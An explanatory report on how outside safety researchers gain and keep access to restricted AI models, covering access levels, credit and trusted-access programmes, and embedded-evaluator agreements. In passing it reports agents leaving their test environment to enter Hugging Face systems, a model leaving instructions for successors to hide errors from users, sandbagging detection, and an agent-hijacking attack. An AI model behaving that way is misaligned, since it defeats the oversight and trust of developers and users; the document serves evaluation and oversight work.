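# How long special access to restricted AI models for safety research lasts, and what protects it

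## What special access is and how it can end

Special access is permission for named outsiders to use an artificial intelligence model that the public cannot use, or to use a different version of a public model or examine it in more depth. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly run them on their own servers. Everyone else sends text through a chat page or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and reads the reply. Some models are never released to the public, and others are released only with safeguards that a safety researcher may need to switch off. Outsiders who need either kind of access depend on the developer's consent, and sometimes on a government's.

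### Why developers restrict models, and whom they let in

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence and security think tank, traces special access to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared versions with partners. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, expected that the technology could soon be used for disinformation. Today the worry is more often hacking or biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so developers offer trusted access, in which verified users get a model with fewer refusals in a sensitive field.

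Developers also restrict access for reasons other than misuse. A developer may doubt the model itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Developers also fear theft. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that an outsider who sees a model's raw probabilities can work out parts of its architecture, and that a testing firm with several clients might carry know-how from one to the next. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. RUSI adds another possible motive, that talk of danger raises the market's expectations. The motive probably determines what a developer will concede in negotiations. A company that fears theft may let outsiders work on its premises, whereas one that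 doubts its model may offer nothing until it has finished its own tests.

Academics mostly work with models that the public can buy access to. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that Google supported, cites earlier research in which some large developers gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models while others were fairly open. Security defenders want the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing serves them. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safeguards. METR, for instance, measures how much of a substantial task a model can carry out by itself, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI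 says it began supporting independent tests before release with GPT-4.

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement.

### How deep access goes

Ordinary users get a finished model that has been trained to refuse some requests, and separate filter programs, called classifiers, block some inputs and outputs. Deeper access can mean using the same model with its classifiers off, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Testers may also get checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training, which let them see when a behaviour first appeared. The deepest access to the model itself includes its internal numbers. Access can also extend beyond the model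 to the training data, test reports, monitoring records, source code and the people who did the work.

Charnock and colleagues sorted much of this into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each specifying how deeply testers can access the model, how much information they get, and how much time they have. They did this because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without saying what that means.

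| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, including those of checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read the model's reasoning; switch classifiers off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
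| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect activations and gradients, choose the training objective, examine the classifiers directly | Also the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

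At AL1, a researcher can test whether a model that refuses a request is able to fulfill it. For example, if the public model refuses to explain a step in growing a pathogen, the researcher can ask the helpful-only version and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the answer is correct, only the safeguards kept the public model from giving it. A muddled answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, but a better prompt might still produce a correct one. Researchers at AL1 can't fully rule this out because they can't try every prompt.

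AL2 allows the tester to measure how likely a rare and dangerous answer is. A language model writes piece by piece and gives each piece a probability; the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities yields the chance that it would write exactly that text. Take an answer that the model would produce once in 10,000 attempts. With prompts alone, a tester needs about 10,000 attempts on average to see it once, and many more to estimate its frequency. With log-probabilities the tester can compute the figure directly. (The figure covers one wording only, and a dangerous answer can have many.)

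At AL3, a tester may need to find out whether a model is doing badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One method uses activations, the values inside the network as it handles a prompt. The tester trains a small detector, or probe, to tell the activations of honest attempts from those of deliberate failures, then runs it during the real test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, on a closed model; the supporting evidence came from models whose internals anyone can download. That has begun to change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Goodfire, a company that analyses model internals, as one of four outside assessors. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI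 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

Real arrangements mix the levels. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR query their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, which is AL1 on the model side, but they also described how they used and monitored AI internally. The levels don't cover source code or conversations with staff. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for a period, can get some of both. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of source code, monitoring systems and discussions with its engineers, "based on what each evaluation needs".

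The labels' meanings also vary between papers. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. An agreement that promised "AL1 access" would leave it unclear whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning, so it is safer to list the items covered.

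### What makes access durable

Whether access is durable comes down to four separate questions.

1. Does it last for the stated term?
2. Does it carry over to the next model?
3. Does it keep its depth?
4. Can someone end it without notice or reasons?

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces the organization's four-month pilot inside OpenAI. The pilot could run its full term without Apollo Research getting access to the next model.

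Access is hard to carry over to a new model because most permissions attach to a particular model, and developers replace models quickly. METR designed its risk report around this problem. It assesses the company, whatever model the company has at the time, and means to repeat the assessment periodically. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a weaker arrangement for its work at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and a shared intention to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still open.

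Access to one version of a model does not guarantee access to another, so a researcher who needs both has to ask for both. They might need the newer model to judge present danger and the older one to check last year's finding. Charnock and colleagues use "stable" access to mean continued use of the same model after newer versions have replaced it.

Reduced depth of access is the easiest failure to miss. The account still works and the model has the same name, but the developer has turned a classifier back on, cut the number of queries or stopped returning log-probabilities. The researcher may have no baseline to compare with. RUSI reports that security researchers have complained that they do not understand what type of access they have been given. The model itself can also change. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of reproducibility in that field, warns that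 the outputs of proprietary models "can change silently" behind an unchanged interface.

Whether an outsider gets notice and reasons when access ends depends on who makes the decision. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A voluntary agreement may last for years and still give the outsider no commitment to cite when it ends.

### The four ways access ends

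Special access can end because its term expires, and security specialists want it to have an end date. Hurel and colleagues count time-bound access among the established principles of security and include "access persistence" among the seven risk categories in their threat list. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that switch off automatically, like those auditors use in other industries. Researchers, however, want continuity. A renewal date with a new security check would give each side part of what it wants.

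**The developer retires the model.** It stops running the model for everyone, usually because a newer one has replaced it. Nobody has accused the researcher of anything, and they may still be in good standing with a programme that no longer offers the model they need.

**The developer withdraws access.** The model still exists and the company still runs it, but a person, a group or all outsiders can no longer use it. The cause may be a breach of the rules, a change of policy or a safety scare. A developer that pauses to fix its safeguards may have good reason to shut evaluators out during those weeks, although independent scrutiny would be most useful then.

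**A government orders or asks the developer to end access.** In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, RUSI reports. An agreement between researcher and developer can deal in advance with expiry, retirement and withdrawal, but it can do much less about a government order, which the developer has to obey whatever it has promised.

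### Why interruption damages research

Experiments usually compare conditions, and the comparison is valid only if every condition uses the same model. A researcher who loses access after testing half the conditions therefore cannot complete the comparison. The loss is worse because useful findings tend to come late. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run those that failed. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week.

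CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, suggests how useful the later weeks of access can be. CAISI had early access and continued testing after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the team found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it would have reported the product as safer than it was.

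Some safety work, such as a single check of one model before release, may need only a fixed period of access. The case for continued access is strongest when others must be able to confirm the finding. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer cannot simply publish its best runs if outsiders can repeat the tests. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* suggests that studies of proprietary models include at least one open model as a baseline. Another team can then repeat the method, although the open model cannot show what the restricted one would have done. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern in medicine and examines the use of the most frequently mentioned models across the PubMed index.

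The best-known interruption came in March 2023, when OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support by Thursday for Codex, an early code-writing model that outsiders could use fairly freely (the company later reused the name for a product). About a hundred academic papers had used it, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, and nobody would have been able to check their results. Researchers protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will continue to support it for researchers", as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports. A public outcry over a well-known model saved the access. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement, working on a model the public has never seen, would find it much harder to raise one.

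## How researchers are admitted and how programmes grow

Outsiders get access to a developer's models through research credits, trusted access or an invitation. Credits lower the price of models that anyone can buy. Invitations are mostly for the developer's most restricted models, and the developer itself chooses who gets access to those.

### Research credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program pays for up to $1,000 of API use. People at universities and other research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits that do research, if they are in a country where OpenAI offers the API. Staff review applicants' proposals in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff check whether the project fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. The credits arrive four to six weeks after the quarter's review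 ends, so someone who applies in early April may not start work until August.

The credits last 12 months, and OpenAI does not extend or renew them. Researchers who need more have to apply again. Those who change university also have to reapply, because OpenAI won't transfer credits to a new institution.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar grant, normally $1,000, for work on AI safety and alignment. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They sometimes receive thousands in a week and reply only to the people they accept, so rejected applicants don't learn why.

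Neither grant gives access to a restricted model or exempts the holder from the company's usage policy. The researchers who test safeguards hardest run the greatest risk of losing their accounts, because someone studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) sends much the same text as someone with bad intentions. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts break the policy often enough to pass a set threshold, and it makes no allowance for grant holders. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

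Anthropic offers two ways round this. An employee who already works closely with the researcher can request an exemption, and a bug bounty programme rewards people who find jailbreaks. The exemption is probably more useful, but a newcomer with no contact at Anthropic can't get one. Anthropic also has a form for requesting access to retired models, which it grants in special cases at normal prices. This could spare a researcher the trouble that Codex users had in 2023, but approval isn't guaranteed.

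### Trusted access

The wording of a request to find vulnerabilities doesn't show whether the user means to repair the code or attack it, so OpenAI decided to check the user too. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this reasoning for a pilot that began in February. Individuals and organisations can join. Once OpenAI has vetted them, its classifiers block less of their work on tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a repair holds. The classifiers still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

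By May the programme had more than one level, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ, using a published flaw in a common web component. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a defensive tool such as a version scanner. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the exploit against a live outside server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it does not expect the model to be much more capable than standard GPT-5.5.

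OpenAI sets stricter conditions for greater access. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger verification, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses. From 1 June 2026 it also required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects against phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resists phishing. The rule makes sense because anyone who stole a trusted member's login could use the same model.

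OpenAI said in February that it expected to change the programme as it learned from early participants. Members remain subject to OpenAI's ordinary terms of use. An organisation would be safest to treat its approval as permission under the current rules.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Applicants describe their intended work, and Anthropic then relaxes the safeguards on a named account. According to Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one recipient made public, the programme unblocks basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), simulated attacks and searches for bugs that carry a reward. Approval covers one "organisation", Anthropic's word for a customer account, so a team that uses several accounts must apply for each.

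In biology, developers look more closely at the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* says applicants must be able to prove, among other things, their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of life sciences models, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) adds that the research must have a clear public benefit, and that the organisation must have controls against misuse and keep the model to approved users in a secure setting.

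An institution goes through these steps, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lays out:

1. Someone with authority to represent the institution opens a request and completes the checks on the organisation.
2. The applicant describes the research and the intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.
3. OpenAI decides which tier the institution qualifies for. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology.
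4. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorises activation.
5. The institution's own administrator switches the model on for the approved users.

At a US university without an OpenAI enterprise agreement, a laboratory's principal investigator applies instead through the Rosalind Academic Plan. Approval covers only that laboratory. The plan excludes the API, so it is better suited to using the model than to testing it, which usually means sending thousands of prompts under controlled conditions.

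Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Participants get biology safeguards designed for professional research, and the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Access lasts for a fixed term. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a survey of published access terms, records 365 days for standard access and about 182 for high-risk access, so Anthropic reviews high-risk access about twice as often.

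### Access by invitation

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of launch partners access to Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director in the White House, says that companies with Mythos looked for vulnerabilities, tried out defensive routines and learned what such models could do in security. She called it "a limited preview", which suggests an experiment the developer can end when it likes.

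OpenAI has similar arrangements alongside its application forms. From the start of its cyber programme, teams that needed more permissive models could only express interest in an invite-only scheme. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which weighs their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

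The lack of an open application route affects safety researchers most when they want to study unreleased models. Anthropic reserves these for "a very limited number" of partnerships that test models before release, and its credits programme does not give access to them. Foreign researchers may have to wait even if Anthropic is willing to admit them. In September 2026 it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government on admitting more, including foreign ones.

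### What published terms leave out

Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, wanted to know what happens between an award of AI access and the first permitted use. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public documents for 15 routes by which academic and non-profit researchers could get AI models or computing power. She excluded two general cloud-credit schemes that did not mention AI and three programmes whose deadlines had passed. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the remaining ten, and public or academic bodies ran the other four. Each programme was then coded on ten points in two separate passes, both done with help from an AI model and without seeing the other's answers.

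Both passes found only three hidden institutional requirements for admission across the ten programmes, fewer than Lavinda had expected. More was missing about what happens after admission. Operators of nine programmes spelled out who could apply, but in six cases they didn't say how long access lasted, and in seven they reported nothing about use or results. One pass found that five programmes left liability open, and the other found seven. For eight or nine programmes, the public terms did not establish that a researcher could begin the intended work after the award without a further step by the university. Lavinda included unclear cases in that count, so it doesn't mean that eight or nine universities would obstruct the work.

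The four programmes with a stated duration all set it at 365 days or less.

Lavinda used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the two passes agreed. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It was low for both liability (0.355) and the direct path from award to use (0.275). The passes agreed on duration for all ten programmes, which makes duration the firmest of the results that matter here. However, two passes that both rely on AI are more likely than two independent people to misread a document in the same way.

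A programme may also have a set duration that its public terms don't mention. Lavinda recorded no duration for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, OpenAI's offer of free subscriptions. But three weeks before she saved her documents, the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to its staff, had described one year of free access. Lavinda warns that negotiated terms may differ from published ones. She also notes that her ten programmes are mostly American and that her findings reflect a single day.

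The other half of the study covers her own award, a workspace for 25 people. Her university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she asked whether supervised students could use the workspace on public data and what approval that would need. The system created a ticket, but she had no answer after 18 days, and the university had still not replied when she published. Her case shows how an award can go unused while everyone follows the rules, though a single case that the applicant chose and described herself can't show how common such delays are. If the year had already begun, 18 days would be about 5% of it, so a researcher does well to get the university's clearance before the start date.

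### How the programmes grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber because of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on complex tasks by itself for hours or days. The model's new safeguards could block legitimate security work. OpenAI also expected other companies to release models with similar skills soon, including some that would be free to download, and wanted defenders to have access to its own model first. It committed $10 million in API credits to the pilot.

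In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or asset managers, and the first four recipients of the credits. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from real use before widening access further. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to test the model's cyber abilities and safeguards. OpenAI expanded the programme in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber because approved members who did penetration testing were still running into refusals.

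The programme moved through three generations of models in three months. Ordinary members seem to have kept up, since OpenAI described security teams as already using GPT-5.5 through the programme about two weeks after its release. But OpenAI restricted the preview of the most permissive version to critical infrastructure. Its promise to approved customers covers "versions of existing models", which leaves open whether they will get the next model.

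OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, saying they would "continue to get access to the latest Rosalind models". Continued access therefore depends on eligibility, which OpenAI decides. Only a limited set of organisations with Research approval can use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery approval doesn't count, and approval for another Rosalind model does not by itself give access to the new one through the API. However, Research customers can still select GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for existing workflows, so a group halfway through a set of experiments can finish on the model it began with, although OpenAI does not say how long the older model will stay available.

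Glasswing grew faster. In early June Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations beyond its initial set, but days later the directive of 12 June shut everyone out. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic was eager to reach more businesses, and security specialists thought they had little time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, approval from the Cyber Verification Program did not yet cover it. Members could then use certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic said they would get Mythos-class models "in the near future".

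Free subscription programmes can give each researcher less as numbers rise. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in summer 2026 with places for 10,000 researchers and a plan for 100,000 through 2027. Each could use its frontier models and invite up to four collaborators. The first wave brought more than 13,000 applications, representing as many as 65,000 seats, and OpenAI put new applicants on a waiting list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* explains that by November the offer had shrunk to three seats on the mid-priced Plus plan for up to 12 months. Demand was probably one reason. Earlier award holders kept their original terms, a practice known as grandfathering, and this is the clearest case in these programmes of a promise surviving a policy change. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) set a one-year term from the outset for 10,000 seats, free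 or at $15 a month.

### The RUSI taskforce's proposals

Each of these programmes has its own entry test. RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce tried to describe a common one for outside evaluators of closed models. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts and three workshops for the taskforce's May 2026 report. They noted that OpenAI's cyber programme has a vetting system but doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation, and that elsewhere developers still decide case by case.

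Under these proposals, the developer would assess the evaluator's security before access begins, and personnel would be screened. Evaluators would log in with hardware keys, developers would limit each connection to the agreed task, and both sides would review session records. At the end, logins would expire automatically, and the two sides would work through a checklist and look for forgotten accounts. The developer would be responsible for the technical measures, and the two sides would share responsibility for most of the procedures and all the contract terms. Those terms include a deadline, set in hours, for reporting dangerous capabilities and some legal protection for good-faith research.

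How strict the controls should be depends on the kind of access the evaluator has. The taskforce rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind, and sending prompts and reading outputs as among the least dangerous. It thought access to the computers that run the model was the hardest to detect and revoke. These ratings are based largely on expert judgement and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues ask for data from real evaluations to correct them.

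The proposed next steps have three aims. Developers, evaluators and policymakers would first agree on common terms for levels of access. They would then agree on standards for how a developer grants, secures, monitors and revokes access. Finally, they would share information about incidents and revise the ratings as evidence comes in.

The taskforce's list of controls deals with security and includes no minimum term or notice period for the evaluator. An evaluator that adopts the controls removes one of a developer's reasons for refusing access, but it would still have to negotiate separately how long the access lasts.

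## The terms of an access agreement

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow its most advanced work, starting by letting outside evaluators in. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave little weight to their findings.

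Altman made his promise in a social media post. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and the evaluators can hold OpenAI only to those agreements. METR's agreement covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Extent | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
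| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
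| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Continuing work with OpenAI's researchers | Lessons as the work progresses |

Anthropic granted deeper access in October, when it gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected security specialists' reactions. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of them. Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to be there, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

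### Scope

OpenAI and Apollo built their agreement around four claims, which Apollo had set out in October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring such behaviour out.
3. No model has attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

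To test these claims, Apollo receives relevant code and datasets, along with reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and it can prompt checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

A scope that lists both claims and models can contradict itself. The third claim covers every model that OpenAI's staff have used, so an evaluator who sees only one training run can't confirm it. A similar contradiction seems to have led to the December dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible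 embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports him saying that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, sided with Apollo in a memo that called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke the agreement or Apollo signed a narrow one.

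An evaluator can prevent this by having the claims determine the agreement's other terms. The developer would then have to supply whatever the evaluator reasonably needs to test each claim, for every model the claim covers. A developer that refuses such terms keeps a limit on how much of its work outsiders see and how much staff time they use.

An access agreement's exceptions matter as much as its scope. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. However, a developer could call almost any part of its training process intellectual property, and an evaluator who hasn't seen a document can't easily show that it was withheld to avoid embarrassment. The evaluator is better protected if the developer must put any refusal in writing within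 a few days, give the ground for it and offer a substitute, such as a supervised reading on its premises. A developer may resist this because its reasons could reveal some of what it wants to protect.

METR accepted a narrow scope, but within the chosen run it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had asked for more. METR's October proposal called for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying the same questions.

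### People

Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it may suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI. The two sides record formal conversations. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

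Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, thought only two of the four evaluators could really talk to employees, who she says "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio). None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

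Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to make other staff more cautious with outsiders.

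All three dismissed employees saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were bargaining over small improvements in access during his last week, and that he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three have reason to be critical, but Balesni's account fits what OpenAI and the evaluators have published, and Korbak had handled outside access directly.

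An agreement can let any willing employee speak to the evaluator without notifying management, and it can forbid retaliation against those who do. Open contact also helps access last, because an evaluator with a single approved contact loses its route into the company if that person leaves. A developer that refuses open contact keeps control over confidential information and avoids the risk that a public report will present an employee's casual remark as a finding.

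### Models covered

An access agreement that lists named models is a poor fit for Apollo's research on whether models try to subvert the controls on their successors. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from the user. An evaluator with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could find such instructions, but would need access to the next model to learn whether it followed them.

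The agreement can instead cover a category, such as the most capable model in internal use at any time during the term. Apollo proposes a standing arrangement of this kind, called training-run assessments, in which an outside party would examine the later stages of training for each major release, including intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

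Developers can reasonably object to promising access to a model that doesn't exist yet and whose dangers they can't foresee. A clause can address this objection by covering successor models automatically but giving the developer a short period to object to a particular one on security grounds. The developer then has to explain any exclusion, whereas under a list of named models the evaluator has to ask for each addition.

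### Term and renewal

Four months is long by the standards of the field. Until recently, evaluators often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the research, with spot checks and corrections. Many releases had no disclosed period, so the figures are examples that may not be typical.

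| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
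| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, matching the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate. Apollo received its first Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before release and declined to give any formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

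An access agreement should say when in development access starts, because more time with the finished model would not reveal every risk. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on how the company monitors the model as well as on the model itself. The term should start on the day the evaluator's accounts work, since a three-week delay would otherwise use up half of a six-week pilot like Transluce's.

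The November agreements protect renewal less than they protect the term. Transluce and OpenAI "share the intent" to do the second assessment, and OpenAI and METR have "preliminarily agreed" on theirs. OpenAI could probably drop either without breaking a contract. An evaluator is better protected if the agreement renews automatically unless the developer gives written reasons for ending it some weeks before it expires. A developer that refuses automatic renewal can renegotiate each time or choose a less demanding evaluator, without explaining why it let the old agreement lapse.

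Employee-like access describes how much an evaluator can see, but it would not settle how long the access lasts or what protects it. Most employees in the United States can lose their jobs without notice, so an evaluator treated exactly like an employee could lose access just as quickly.

### Suspension

A suspension clause works best if it lists the permitted grounds. A security incident in the systems the evaluator uses, a serious breach by the evaluator, and a legal order would cover most needs. The developer would suspend only the affected accounts or systems, give written notice, and review the decision by a fixed date. To protect the research, the agreement would also add the lost days to the end of the term and require the developer to preserve the model versions and records the evaluator was using, because extra days are of little use if those versions no longer exist.

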